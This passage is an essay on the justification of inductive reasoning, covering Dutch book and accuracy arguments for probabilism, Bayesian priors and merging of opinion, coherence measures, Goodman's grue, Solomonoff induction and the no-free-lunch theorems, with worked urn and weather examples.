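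The argument goes back to Frank Ramsey's essay "Truth and Probability". But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that Ramsey mentioned the danger only in passing, and that people still dispute what he meant to show by it. Bruno de Finetti developed the argument more fully.

The Dutch book argument assumes that credences fix the prices at which a person will bet, and that someone who would accept each of two bets alone would also accept both together. Real people may dislike gambling, or realize after the first bet that adding the second would guarantee a loss, and refuse it. De Finetti and Leonard Savage avoided some of these problems by imagining a miser who wants only money and values every dollar equally. It is harder to explain why losing money should reveal anything wrong with a belief. Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, quotes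 Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara's complaint that such losses are irrelevant to whether the beliefs are true.

The best answer treats the bookmaker as a way of dramatising an inconsistency. The two bets together are worth exactly $1, like a dollar bill, but the person values them at $1.20. Joyce accepts this reading and still finds it insufficient, because the inconsistency is in what the person values, and an epistemologist wants to know what is wrong with the beliefs. (Philosophers use similar arguments to show that preferences should be consistent, where this complaint has less force.)

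### A certain gain in accuracy

Joyce's own argument appeals to accuracy instead of money. He compares credences to estimates. An estimate that a baseball player will get 3.27 hits in ten at-bats can't be exactly right, but it can be close. Similarly, a credence is more accurate the closer it is to 1 if the statement is true, or to 0 if it is false. One measure of error, named after the meteorologist Brier, is the sum of the squares of these distances.

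For credences of 0.6 and 0.6, the penalty is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. For 0.5 and 0.5, it is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. The person is therefore certain to become more accurate by switching to 0.5 and 0.5, even without learning anything about the weather. The table adds an example from Joyce, where credences of 0.6 and 0.2 are less accurate than 0.7 and 0.3 in either case.

| Credence in rain | Credence in no rain | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it doesn't |
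|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.62 | 0.02 |

(Joyce averages the two squares instead of adding them, which halves every penalty and changes nothing else.)

The reason is geometrical. The two credences are the coordinates of a point on a graph. If it rains, the perfectly accurate point is (1, 0), and if it doesn't, it is (0, 1). The coherent points are those on the straight line between these two. Moving any other point at right angles onto the line brings it closer to both ends. If the credences add up to 1 + e, this move subtracts e/2 from each and cuts the penalty by e²/2, whether or not it rains. Here e is 0.2, so the reduction is 0.02. De Finetti proved the corresponding result for any finite number of statements, and Joyce extended it to every measure of inaccuracy that meets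 certain conditions.

The argument depends heavily on these conditions. Suppose the penalty were the plain distance instead of its square. Credences of 0.6 and 0.6 would then have a penalty of 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, the same as credences of 0.5 and 0.5. No coherent pair would have a lower penalty in both cases, so the argument would fail. Joyce's conditions exclude this measure, but Maher, in *Joyce’s Argument for Probabilism*, argues that two of the six are implausible and that the argument fails without them.

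More recent versions usually assume a "strictly proper" measure, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* reports. On such a measure, anyone with coherent credences expects their own credences to have a lower penalty than any others. Plain distance fails this test. Someone who is 60 percent confident of rain would expect a penalty of 0.48 for that credence and only 0.40 for claiming to be certain, so the measure rewards exaggeration, which is a good reason to reject it. Still, the test protects only coherent credences from this problem, and someone who doubts the axioms could ask why those should be protected. Joyce had a related complaint about an earlier accuracy argument by Roger Rosenkrantz, which relied on minimising expected inaccuracy even though expectations make sense only for people who are already coherent.

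If we accept a suitable measure, the argument gives a reason for coherence based on truth, unlike the Dutch book argument. But it is a weak reason to trust any particular coherent credences, because although some coherent set is certain to beat any given incoherent set, most coherent sets are not. If it rains, the incoherent person with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain has a penalty of 0.52, while someone with coherent credences of 0.1 in rain and 0.9 in no rain has a penalty of 1.62.

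### Three learners and ten white balls

Lena, Faye and Uma watch someone draw balls from an urn, and the first ten are white. What probability should they give to the next ball being white?

Lena thinks the person puts each ball back after drawing it. She doesn't know what proportion of the balls are white, and at the start she considered every proportion from 0 to 1 equally likely. If the proportion is x, the probability of n white balls in a row is xⁿ, and the average of xⁿ over all values of x is 1/(n + 1). So she gave ten white balls in a row a probability of 1/11, and eleven a probability of 1/12. After ten white balls, her probability that the next is white is therefore 1/12 divided by 1/11, or 11/12, which is an instance of Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession.

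Faye treats the draws as independent, like tosses of a fair coin, so she still gives the next ball a probability of 1/2 of being white. Uma believes the urn started with 20 white and 20 black balls and that nobody puts any back. By her count, 10 white and 20 black balls are left, so her answer is 1/3.

| | First ball white | First ten all white | Eleventh white, after ten white |
|---|---|---|---|
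| Lena | 1/2 | 0.09 | 11/12 |
| Faye | 1/2 | 0.001 | 1/2 |
| Uma | 1/2 | 0.0002 | 1/3 |

All three learners are coherent and use the standard rule for learning from evidence, so a bookmaker who knows only what they know can't guarantee a profit from them. They agreed about the first ball and saw the same ten draws, but now disagree about whether those draws make another white ball more or less likely. Other coherent learners could assign any other probability from 0 to 1 to the eleventh ball being white.

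Someone who started by giving each of the three views a probability of 1/3 would conclude from the ten draws that Lena is probably right. They would now give her view a probability of 0.99 and the next ball a probability of about 0.91. But that person has a fourth prior. Faye gave no probability to any view except her own, so the draws can't change her mind. If Uma had counted the balls as they went into the urn, her answer would be the right one, but her prior would then contain information from that count, which coherence could not have supplied. If she had made the numbers up, her answer of 1/3 would follow from her prior just as correctly.

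### Merging of opinion

Bayesians often reply that differences between priors matter less as people share more evidence, which is sometimes true. Suppose Karl starts with the credences that Lena would have after seeing eighteen black balls, so his probability that the first ball is white is 0.05. After ten white balls, his probability that the next is white is 0.37, while hers is 0.92. After a thousand, his is 0.98 and hers is 0.999.

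David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem about such cases in 1962. Nielsen and Stewart explain it in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* for two learners who see the same growing body of evidence, which eventually settles every question they have credences about. If Karl assigns probability 0 to everything to which Lena assigns probability 0, then he assigns probability 1 to their opinions merging, meaning that the largest difference between their credences across all statements shrinks to 0. If they assign probability 0 to exactly the same things, Lena also assigns probability 1 to merging.

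Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, proved a similar theorem for a language that includes arithmetic and terms for empirical facts. They also showed that, with probability 1, a learner's credence in each sentence approaches 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. They call a prior dogmatic if it gives probability 0 to a sentence that could be true. No amount of evidence can raise a probability of 0. Two learners will come to agree if neither is dogmatic about anything the other considers possible.

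These results are impressive, but they are weaker than they seem. Gaifman and Snir point out that without further assumptions nobody can estimate how long the "long run" is. If Karl had started as though he had already seen a million black balls, he would give the next ball a probability of about 0.001 of being white, even after seeing a thousand white ones. Also, the "probability 1" in the theorems is the learner's own. Nielsen and Stewart cite Clark Glymour's remark that the result about truth shows only that rational Bayesians are certain they will find the truth. Likewise, Philip Dawid's theorem about calibration shows only that coherent forecasters are certain their forecasts will match the frequencies. Gaifman and Snir call their theorem an "inner justification" and say that it doesn't justify the particular prior.

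The condition about zeros is also easier to violate than it looks. Faye is certain that exactly half of the balls will be white in the long run. Lena spread her credence evenly over infinitely many proportions, so she gives each exact proportion, including one half, a probability of 0. Neither has ruled out any finite series of draws, but their opinions will never merge. If every ball is white, Lena's probability that the next one is white will approach 1, while Faye's will stay at 1/2. If half of them are white, Lena's forecasts will approach Faye's, but Faye will still give a probability of 1 to the long-run proportion being exactly one half, and Lena will still give it 0.

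Nielsen and Stewart prove that learners who share evidence in this way must expect their beliefs either to merge or to move as far apart as possible, with one learner almost certain of something that the other almost entirely rules out. Suppose Mona gives a probability of 0.9 to Lena's view of the draws and 0.1 to Faye's. Mona must then give a probability of 0.9 to merging with Lena and 0.1 to moving as far from her as possible. Lena, however, gives merging with Mona a probability of 1, because everything that is possible for Lena is also possible for Mona. Coherent learners can therefore differ about how likely their beliefs are to merge.

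We could reasonably call it irrational to give probability 0 to something possible when there are few possibilities, but a learner who considers as many possibilities as Lena does must give 0 to nearly all of them. Gaifman and Snir found a related trade-off in which making a prior less dogmatic requires making it more complex, meaning harder to define or compute. Nielsen and Stewart conclude that the condition isn't a requirement of rationality. They also discuss John Earman's suggestion that scientists in a field are a community partly because they rule out the same hypotheses. That may be true of many fields, but defining a community this way guarantees agreement only by excluding anyone who would have disagreed.

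Evidence can also increase disagreement between coherent people in the short run. In one of Nielsen and Stewart's examples, two pollsters give a party's chances of winning an election as 5/12 and 7/12. Both then learn who won each party's primary. The first had thought the party's nominee weak and the second had thought her strong, so their probabilities move to 1/3 and 2/3 without either of them making a mistake.

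### Priors as premises

Subjective Bayesians hold that rationality requires only that credences be coherent and follow the standard rule for learning. They needn't rely on merging. Howson (2000), in *Hume's Problem*, accepts David Hume's argument that no sound reasoning leads from observations alone to conclusions about what nobody has observed. To be sound, such an inference also needs an assumption that favours some of the possibilities compatible with the observations over others, which the prior supplies in Bayesian reasoning.

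Howson compares this to deductive logic. If all swans are white and this bird is a swan, then this bird is white. The inference is valid even if some swans are black, because checking the premises isn't part of logic. On this view, 11/12 is the right answer for Lena because it follows from her prior and ten white balls. Uma's 1/3 likewise follows from her prior. Howson thinks scientific theories may well be close to the truth, but that observation and logic can't show this without a further assumption. He doesn't conclude that people are wrong to rely on science.

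Suppes's *Some Philosophical Reflections on de Finetti's Thought* describes de Finetti as a lifelong pragmatist. De Finetti held that probabilities are only people's degrees of belief. On this view, the urn has no true probability for Lena's prior to match, so it makes little sense to call the prior justified or unjustified. He also explained how someone like Lena can learn from frequencies without believing in unknown chances. She only has to think that the order of the colours is irrelevant, so that any two series of the same length with the same number of white balls are equally probable. Faye and Uma also think the order is irrelevant, but they learn quite differently.

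The demand to justify a prior may be a mistake. *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume's Problem* (de Canson, 2025) reconstructs Howson's view with the help of Charles Sanders Peirce, who argued that people can't begin an inquiry by doubting everything and have to start with the beliefs they actually have. Isaac Levi concluded that people need to justify changes in their beliefs, but not the beliefs they already hold. This is the most persuasive form of the subjective view. It fits ordinary practice, since a scientist who reports a surprising result has to explain why anyone should change their mind, but doesn't have to defend everything else that scientists believe. It also requires nothing impossible of a learner. But like van Cleve's "positists", people who hold this view respond to the regress of reasons by letting justification end in something unjustified, so they don't think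 coherence or anything else justifies the priors.

De Canson argues that the view undermines itself. The standard rule tells learners to keep as much of their old opinions as the new evidence allows, which is hard to justify if those opinions have nothing in their favour. Telling Uma that she ought to believe 1/3 because of her prior already gives that prior some authority. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace argue that the rule maximises expected accuracy, but they calculate the expectation with the learner's own prior, so their argument can persuade only someone who already trusts that prior.

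Howson could fall back on a weaker version of the rule, which forbids only the combination of having Uma's prior, seeing ten white balls, and then giving the next one a probability other than 1/3. Some of the best-known arguments for the standard rule, including a Dutch book argument for changes of belief, support only this version. Deductive logic is similar, since someone who dislikes the conclusion of a valid argument can always give up a premise. But de Canson is right that the weaker version doesn't tell Uma what to believe about the next ball. She could obey it by giving that ball a probability of 1/3 or by deciding that her prior was silly. The weaker version therefore preserves the comparison with logic, but it doesn't solve the problem of induction if a solution has to say which conclusion a learner should draw.

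### A coherent conspiracy theorist

Suppose a man has a credence of 0.6 that officials are covering up a crime, and an inquiry then finds no evidence of it. He gave this result a probability of 0.99 if there was a cover-up, because he thinks a real one would almost certainly fool an inquiry, and 0.90 if there wasn't, because he thinks inquiries sometimes raise false alarms. By Bayes' theorem, his credence should rise to 0.62. If ten inquiries find nothing, and he treats their results as independent given the truth, it should rise to 0.80. His neighbour starts at 0.1 and agrees with him about false alarms, but she thinks an inquiry would miss a real cover-up only 30 percent of the time. After the same ten inquiries, her credence should fall to about two in a million.

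The man does respond to the evidence. If the first inquiry had reported a cover-up, his credence would have fallen to 0.13, because he thinks real conspirators would never have allowed such a report. This is a very strange way to interpret an inquiry, but it is coherent. The merging theorems don't guarantee that he and his neighbour will come to agree, since they assume evidence that eventually settles the question, and the two disagree about what the inquiries indicate. If he thought the conspirators could fake everything that anyone will ever observe, no evidence would distinguish a world with a cover-up from one without, and his credence would stay at 0.6.

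A subjective Bayesian can point out that actual conspiracy theorists are often incoherent and might change their minds if shown this, but they could remove an inconsistency by giving up either of the conflicting beliefs, including the true one. The subjective Bayesian can also say that a coherent conspiracy theorist is wrong and his prior absurd, but this criticism relies on the critic's own prior, and the conspiracy theorist can make the same criticism in return. This is the alternative systems objection applied to credences instead of beliefs. The conspiracy theorist is justified in the sense that he meets his own standards, but his coherence gives the rest of us no reason to think his beliefs are likely to be true.

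### Adding rules for priors

Objective Bayesians try to exclude people like the conspiracy theorist by placing further constraints on priors. One proposal is to require that every possibility get a probability above 0. This doesn't work for a learner who has as many possibilities to consider as Lena does. For other learners the requirement is too weak, because the conspiracy theorist already meets it.

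Another is David Lewis's Principal Principle. Roughly, someone who knows the objective chance of an event should have a credence equal to that chance. Anyone who knows that 70 percent of the balls are white and the draw is fair should have a credence of 0.7 that the next ball is white. Strevens (2004), in *Bayesian confirmation theory*, argues that this principle is the real source of the constraints that Bayesians seem to place on inductive reasoning. His claim is plausible for urns. The principle would also make the man and his neighbour agree about how often inquiries miss real cover-ups if they knew the chance, but nobody knows it. Nielsen and Stewart note that the principle usually settles only small parts of a person's credences.

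The oldest proposal, the principle of indifference, is to treat possibilities equally unless there is a reason to favour one. Lena, Faye and Uma all do this, but their answers differ because they apply the principle to different things. Lena treats all the proportions equally. Faye treats all series of colours equally, so ten white balls are exactly as probable for her as any other ten results. Uma treats all the orders in which the forty balls could come out equally. The principle of maximum entropy, which is to adopt the most evenly spread probabilities that fit what one knows, has the same problem. If Lena applied it to series of colours and knew nothing else about them, she would reason as Faye does and never learn anything from the draws. For the conspiracy theorist, indifference between "cover-up" and "no cover-up" would mean a starting credence of 0.5, close to the one he had.

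Some priors can still be better than others. Lena's will serve her well if the proportion of white balls is stable and she has no idea what it is, Faye's if the draws are like coin tosses, and Uma's if she has counted correctly. *Why Not Bayes* argues more generally that a logic of induction has to restrict what happens in the world more than consistency does. A rule that chose Lena's prior over Faye's would therefore rest on an assumption about urns. The no-free-lunch theorems about learning suggest that priors favouring simple hypotheses also rest on assumptions about the world, and such assumptions have to be checked by observation.

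## What a standard of coherence already assumes

Someone who can't justify a prior might try to do without one by comparing whole systems of belief and choosing the most coherent. This would be neutral if people who disagreed about the world could still agree on which system is most coherent, but there are several reasons to think they can't.

Bertrand Russell argued in 1948 that one fact can make another more or less probable only if we assume laws that connect them. Van Cleve thinks rough generalisations would do as well as laws. In his example, someone seems to remember seeing a skunk last night, smelling one, and going to bed with the lid on the dustbin. The bin is now on its side with rubbish all around it. These things fit together well, but only for a person who believes that skunks smell, that they raid bins, and that bins rarely fall over on their own. Someone who thought skunks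 never left the forest would find the memories odd and couldn't use them to explain the mess.

Russell's claim is too strong for purely logical relations, because nobody needs a law of nature to see that "the bin is upright" conflicts with "the bin is not upright". But a standard of fit that used only logic would exclude very little. Lena, Faye and Uma, who drew different conclusions from the same ten white balls, would all pass it.

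The argument is especially awkward for Lewis's account of memory, in which memories are only slightly credible until their coherence makes them more so. Coherence depends on generalisations, which people learn from instances they remember. Russell concluded that some memories must be enough for knowledge by themselves, though later evidence can overturn them.

A coherentist would prefer to say that the generalisations belong to the system too, and that the whole system becomes justified at once. This avoids the circle, but whether the memories cohere then depends on which generalisations the system includes. They cohere if it includes the belief that skunks raid bins, but not if it includes the belief that skunks never leave the forest. To choose between these two beliefs by their fit with everything else, we need further generalisations about what is evidence for what.

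### Measures that disagree

Two people who agree about every probability can still disagree about coherence, because they may measure it differently. Tomoji Shogenji proposed this ratio in 1999:

P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

It gives the number of times more probable it is that both claims are true than it would be if they had nothing to do with each other. David Glass and Erik Olsson independently proposed a measure of overlap:

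P(A and B) / P(A or B)

This is the probability that both claims are true, given that at least one is. Suppose Tom has a 1 percent chance of keeping a tarantula and a 1 percent chance of keeping a scorpion, and half of the people who keep one also keep the other. Suppose also that two neighbouring towns each have a 50 percent chance of rain tomorrow, and there is a 45 percent chance that it will rain in both.

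| Claims | Each claim | Both | At least one | Shogenji's ratio | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's pets | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 50 | 0.33 |
| Rain in the two towns | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1.8 | 0.82 |

The claims about pets are much more coherent than the claims about rain by Shogenji's ratio, but much less coherent by overlap. The ratio depends heavily on how improbable the claims are. If two claims each have probability 0.5, the ratio can't exceed 2 even if they are the same claim, but if each has probability 0.01, it can reach 100. Olsson suggested that overlap measures how far the claims agree, while the ratio measures how striking their agreement is. This distinction is sensible, but it doesn't determine which system to choose.

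Each measure also has some strange results. Two unrelated claims that each have a probability of 0.99 have an overlap of 0.98, so a collection of platitudes can look very coherent. Shogenji's ratio correctly gives them a score of 1, which means no connection. Overlap also never increases when someone adds a claim to a set, because the addition can't make it more probable that all the claims are true or less probable that at least one is. But "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety can't fly" seem to fit together better once we add "Tweety is a penguin". (They do so, as Russell would point out, because we believe that penguins are birds that can't fly.)

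The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several more measures, including one by Branden Fitelson that averages the support among all the subsets of a set, and reports that there is no consensus on which is best. Even a consensus would not make coherence a guide to truth in every case, because of the impossibility theorems of Bovens, Hartmann and Olsson. Nor would it make the standard neutral, because all these measures take prior probabilities as inputs. Someone who believes that people with tarantulas can't stand scorpions will give a probability near 0 to Tom's keeping both, which makes the same two claims incoherent by either measure.

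### Green and grue

A simple rule, such as preferring the system in which the unobserved cases are most like the observed ones, doesn't avoid these disputes. Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, that this rule gives opposite predictions in different vocabularies.

Something is "grue" if it is green and examined before 2030, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and so is also grue. An emerald dug up in 2031 will be green if it resembles the examined ones in being green, but blue if it resembles them in being grue.

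The date in the definition of "grue" doesn't by itself show that the word is artificial, because whether a definition needs a date depends on which words we start with. Suppose that some people grow up with "grue" and with "bleen", which applies to things examined before 2030 that are blue and to other things that are green. We would have to define "green" for them as grue if examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise, so to them "green" would be the word with a date in its definition.

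Coherence can't settle the matter. If these people give each statement about grue the probability that we give to the matching statement about green, any measure that depends only on probabilities and logical relations will give their system the same score as ours. Goodman answered that "green" is a better word for predictions because people have used it successfully in so many of them. This is reasonable for us, but it relies on the history of a language, and the other people could say the same about "grue".

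*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a numerical version of the problem. An unknown function takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a whole number in the same range. Given 4, 8 and 11, it returns the same number each time. Nearly everyone will guess that the function is x and that it returns 0 for 0. But if the arithmetic wraps around at 19, as hours do at 12, x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 also fits all three observations, and it returns 9 for 0.

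The size of the family a rule belongs to doesn't favour either x or the strange function. A statistician might prefer x because it belongs to a small family, the straight lines, and a rule chosen from a small family is less likely to fit the data by luck. But this arithmetic has 19² = 361 lines of the form ax + b and also exactly 361 functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b, including the strange function. The second family was designed to fit the observations, but somebody who started with it would think the same about the lines.

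### The shortest program

The formula x is still much shorter than x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that makes this kind of simplicity precise. It uses a universal machine, an idealised computer that can imitate any other computer given the right program. If coin tosses choose every bit of the machine's program, the Solomonoff prior of a sequence is the probability that the machine's output begins with that sequence. A particular program of L bits comes up with probability 2⁻ᴸ, so sequences that short programs can produce are more probable. To predict the next symbol, the learner compares the probabilities of the possible continuations.

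Suppose we measure errors by log loss, so that a predictor loses log₂(1/p) bits when it gave probability p to what happened. With this prior, the Solomonoff predictor's total loss on any sequence exceeds that of any rival program by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of the rival program. So if some short program predicts the data well, the Solomonoff predictor will soon do nearly as well.

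But the length of a program depends on the machine. Write 1 for a white ball and 0 for a black one, and suppose ten white balls have been drawn from an urn. On one universal machine, the program "print 1 forever" might take 5 bits and the program "print ten 1s, then 0 forever" might take 15. On another, the lengths could be reversed, just as "grue" is simpler to define than "green" in a language that takes "grue" as basic. If we ignore all other programs, someone using the first machine will give odds of 1,024 to 1 that the next ball is white, and someone using the second will give the same odds that it is black.

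The usual answer is the invariance theorem. Let K_U(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x on machine U, and K_V(x) the length of the shortest on machine V. Then

K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c

where c is the length of the program that V needs to imitate U. Since c is the same for every x, it matters less and less as sequences get longer. In the example, if the eleventh ball is white, the user of the second machine loses about 10 bits and then predicts white as confidently as the other person. That is a small loss over a million draws, but it's no help to someone who only needed to know about the eleventh ball.

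Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out that the theorem is limited in this way because it fixes the two machines first and then considers longer and longer sequences. If we fix the sequence first, the difference between the machines can be as large as we like. Rathmanner and Hutter defend the approach, but their *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) concedes that for any short sequence and any continuation of it, some machine predicts that continuation. They propose putting what we already know, perhaps all of science, in front of the sequence so that it is no longer short. This is good advice, but the predictions will then rely on what scientists have observed.

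The Solomonoff prior is also impossible to compute. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 why no usable method can learn every computable pattern, and Sterkenburg gives a short version of the argument. For any predictor that someone could program, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next symbol to which the predictor gives a probability of 0.5 or less. A computer can generate this sequence by running the predictor, but the predictor will never learn it. We could use a computable approximation to the Solomonoff prior instead, but as Neth argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), approximations based on different machines need not come to agree as the data grow. The answer to the problem of choosing a machine therefore fails for every version of the method that anyone could use.

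The choice of machine matters even more for a learner that has to act. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) study AIXI, a theoretical agent that has a Solomonoff prior over possible environments and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. For any routine a computer could follow, such as always pressing the left-hand button, they construct a prior that gives most of its weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent keeps to the routine but gives no reward ever again once the agent deviates. The small remaining weight, ε/(1 + ε), goes to an ordinary Solomonoff prior.

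Let rewards run from 0 to 1, and let ε be 1/8. The agent then expects at most 1/9, or about 0.11, from deviating, so it will never leave a routine from which it expects more than 0.125. It will never find out that its fear is groundless, because both environments look the same to an agent that keeps to the routine. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. The machine that produces it needs only about three extra bits to imitate the ordinary machine, so keeping that number small doesn't guarantee harmless behaviour. On a task that gives a reward of 1 for each symbol predicted correctly, an agent with such a prior could keep to a routine that gets only a third of them right, which is worse than guessing.

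Leike and Hutter also consider a well-known measure that defines an agent's intelligence as its average reward over all computable environments, weighted by a Solomonoff prior. Depending on the universal machine used to define the prior, doing nothing can score as almost the most intelligent policy possible, and AIXI can score as almost the least intelligent. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in these proofs are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring the machine to be easy to simulate on some reference machine only moves the choice to the reference machine.

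All priors favour simplicity in some sense, because any probability distribution corresponds to a code that gives short descriptions to probable things. The description length of an outcome, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of 1 divided by its probability. For Lena, ten white balls in a row have a probability of 1/11 and take 3.5 bits to describe. The same outcome takes 10 bits for Faye and 12.2 for Uma. Asking the three of them to prefer the simplest prediction would not change their predictions. Asking a learner to prefer coherence can also change nothing, since one score for the coherence of a set of labels is the logarithm of its prior probability.

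### No free lunch

David Wolpert proved in the 1990s that if all possible ways of labelling the unseen cases are equally probable, every learning algorithm has the same expected error on those cases. This is one of the "no-free-lunch" theorems. Suppose a learner has seen twenty statements, all correctly labelled true, and has to label three more. There are 2³ = 8 possible sets of correct labels for these three. The table shows how many mistakes three predictions would contain in each case, with T for true and F for false.

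| Correct labels | Predicting TTT | Predicting FFF | Predicting TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| TTF | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| TFT | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| FTT | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| TFF | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| FTF | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| FFT | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| FFF | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Each of the eight possible predictions makes no mistakes in one case, one mistake in three cases, two in three, and three in one, so it makes no difference how the learner chose its prediction. A learner that picks the most coherent labels, by any measure of coherence, does as well on average as one that picks the least coherent.

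This result depends on giving all eight cases the same probability. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, object that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Under that assumption, it is unsurprising that all methods of learning are equally good. Faye's prior for the urn is the same, and Boole pointed out in 1854 that such a prior rules out learning.

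Wolpert replied that anyone who believes in a non-uniform distribution has to justify it, and that for every distribution that favours one algorithm there is another that favours its rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert has to justify the uniform distribution too, and hasn't done so. They are right, so the theorem doesn't show that all algorithms are equally good. But a weaker result holds without any assumption about probabilities. For every algorithm that takes only data as input, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. If the correct labels are FFF, the learner who predicts TTT gets everything wrong and a contrarian gets everything right. Any such algorithm must therefore favour some possibilities over others, and computer scientists call this preference its inductive bias.

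A learner can't get this bias from experience alone. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting argument applies to sequences of problems, so the success of simple functions on thousands of past problems doesn't by itself justify preferring them on the next. However many problems a learner has solved, the next could have any solution, and each solution is compatible with equally many ways of continuing the series. In the paper's model of evolution, creatures are given a number each day and die unless they give the right answer, which is always the number itself. If the original population contained every possible function in equal numbers, only one in nineteen of the creatures that survive 4, 8 and 11 will get the fourth number right, which is no better than chance. Natural selection can improve on chance only if some functions were more common than others at the start.

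### Guarantees that depend on a model

If no algorithm is better than any other in every situation, it's puzzling that researchers can prove theorems about which ones work. Sterkenburg and Grünwald's explanation is that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model, which is a set of hypotheses the user supplies. These theorems guarantee how well the algorithm will do compared with the best hypothesis in that model.

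Their main example is empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. Suppose the model contains N rules and the learner sees n correctly labelled examples, drawn independently from the same source as the future cases. The expected error rate of the chosen rule will then exceed that of the best rule in the model by at most

√(ln N / 2n)

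Suppose a learner has a model of a million rules and chooses the one that makes the fewest mistakes on a thousand examples. On average, the chosen rule's error rate will exceed the best rule's by at most about 0.083, so if the best rule is wrong 5 percent of the time, the chosen one will be wrong at most about 13 percent of the time. Choosing the rule with the most mistakes instead guarantees a result that is, on average, close to the worst rule in the model. This is a good reason to prefer the first method, and it doesn't require any view about which rules are correct.

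This also answers an argument in Wolpert's *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), which describes two scientists who choose between the same favourite algorithms in different ways. One uses cross-validation, which tests each algorithm on data not used to train it and keeps the best. Suppose the other keeps the worst. Wolpert holds that there is no *a priori* basis for preferring the first scientist's conclusions. But if the test data come from the same source as the future cases, the first scientist will end up with nearly the best of the algorithms, and the other with nearly the worst.

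The guarantee has two limits. If the best rule in the model is wrong 45 percent of the time, the algorithm will find a rule that is about as bad. The theorem also assumes that the training labels are correct. A model that labels a thousand statements by how well they fit together has no such labels, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The rule that disagrees least with the model's own labels may not be the one that makes the fewest mistakes.

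Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on Elliott Sober and Samir Okasha, who argued that David Hume was wrong to suppose that all inductive reasoning relies on one very broad assumption, that nature is uniform. Every inference needs some assumption, but different inferences can rely on different ones. A doctor testing a drug relies on beliefs about patients and doses, which other people can question and investigate. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that those investigations will need assumptions too, which will need justifying in turn, and they don't claim to have solved the problem of induction. As *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) puts it, a method can be justified relative to a model, but no model has an absolute justification.

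### Is this a special problem for coherence?

On one reading, these results defeat the claim that coherence alone can justify beliefs about the world. To find the most coherent system, a learner needs generalisations, a measure, a vocabulary and a prior. Different choices of these lead to different systems, and the learner can't use coherence to choose between them without already having a standard of coherence. If the resulting system is accurate, some of the credit belongs to whatever made those choices suitable for this world.

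A coherentist can fairly reply that everybody has this problem. Foundationalists may start from observations, but they still have to draw conclusions about emeralds they haven't seen, and observation alone doesn't tell them whether to expect green or blue. On this view, it is unreasonable to reject a method for having a bias, since every learner needs one, but fair to ask people to state the bias and test it against evidence. Sterkenburg gives similar advice about machine learning. He thinks it is more useful to ask which data a method's assumptions suit than to try to approximate a universal predictor.

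The reply is a good defence of using coherence, but accepting it means giving up the claim that coherence is enough. It also works only if evidence could correct the bias. An agent with a dogmatic prior could state its bias perfectly and still never discover that it was wrong.

Ebtekar and colleagues make the most ambitious recent attempt to say which bias a learner should have. They propose favouring the predictors most accessible to the learner, meaning those that a short program could produce given all the information the learner already has. For a program connected to the internet, that information would include every published method and dataset. They prove that a rival can do much better than an ideal learner of this kind only if the rival's code contains extra information about the data, and that no short program can create such information. Their proposal handles the choice of machine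 more convincingly than the invariance theorem does, because a learner with access to a more suitable machine can use it.

Their result is still relative to the information the learner has. People whose whole library was about grue would find the prediction of blue emeralds more accessible, and the theorem would hold for them too. Ebtekar and colleagues say they can't be sure that their ideal learner will predict accurately, only that no realistic alternative would be substantially better. The ideal learner is also incomputable, so Sterkenburg's doubts about what designers of real learners can learn from it still apply.

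For neural networks, even stating the bias is difficult, because nobody wrote it down. In a 2025 study that Sterkenburg discusses, Chris Mingard and colleagues chose networks' parameters at random and looked at which functions the networks computed. Functions that a standard data compression method could describe briefly came up far more often than others. This is informative about the networks, but as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues, finding that a learner prefers simple hypotheses doesn't explain why that preference is good. Part of the explanation has to be that the data people give to networks are often simple in the same way.

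People can still test a bias that they cannot write down. They can test whatever makes one set of labels more coherent than another to a pretrained model by checking a random 50 of the thousand labels against an external source. If 47 are right, that is good evidence that most of the other 950 are right too. It is much weaker evidence about the model's labels for statements on another subject, unless there is reason to think its mistakes there would be similar.

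## Inferring that a source is reliable from its own outputs

A learner without a reference work can't check fifty labels against one, but might try to judge a source by its own outputs. Epistemologists call this bootstrapping. Most of them think it can't work, but they disagree about why.

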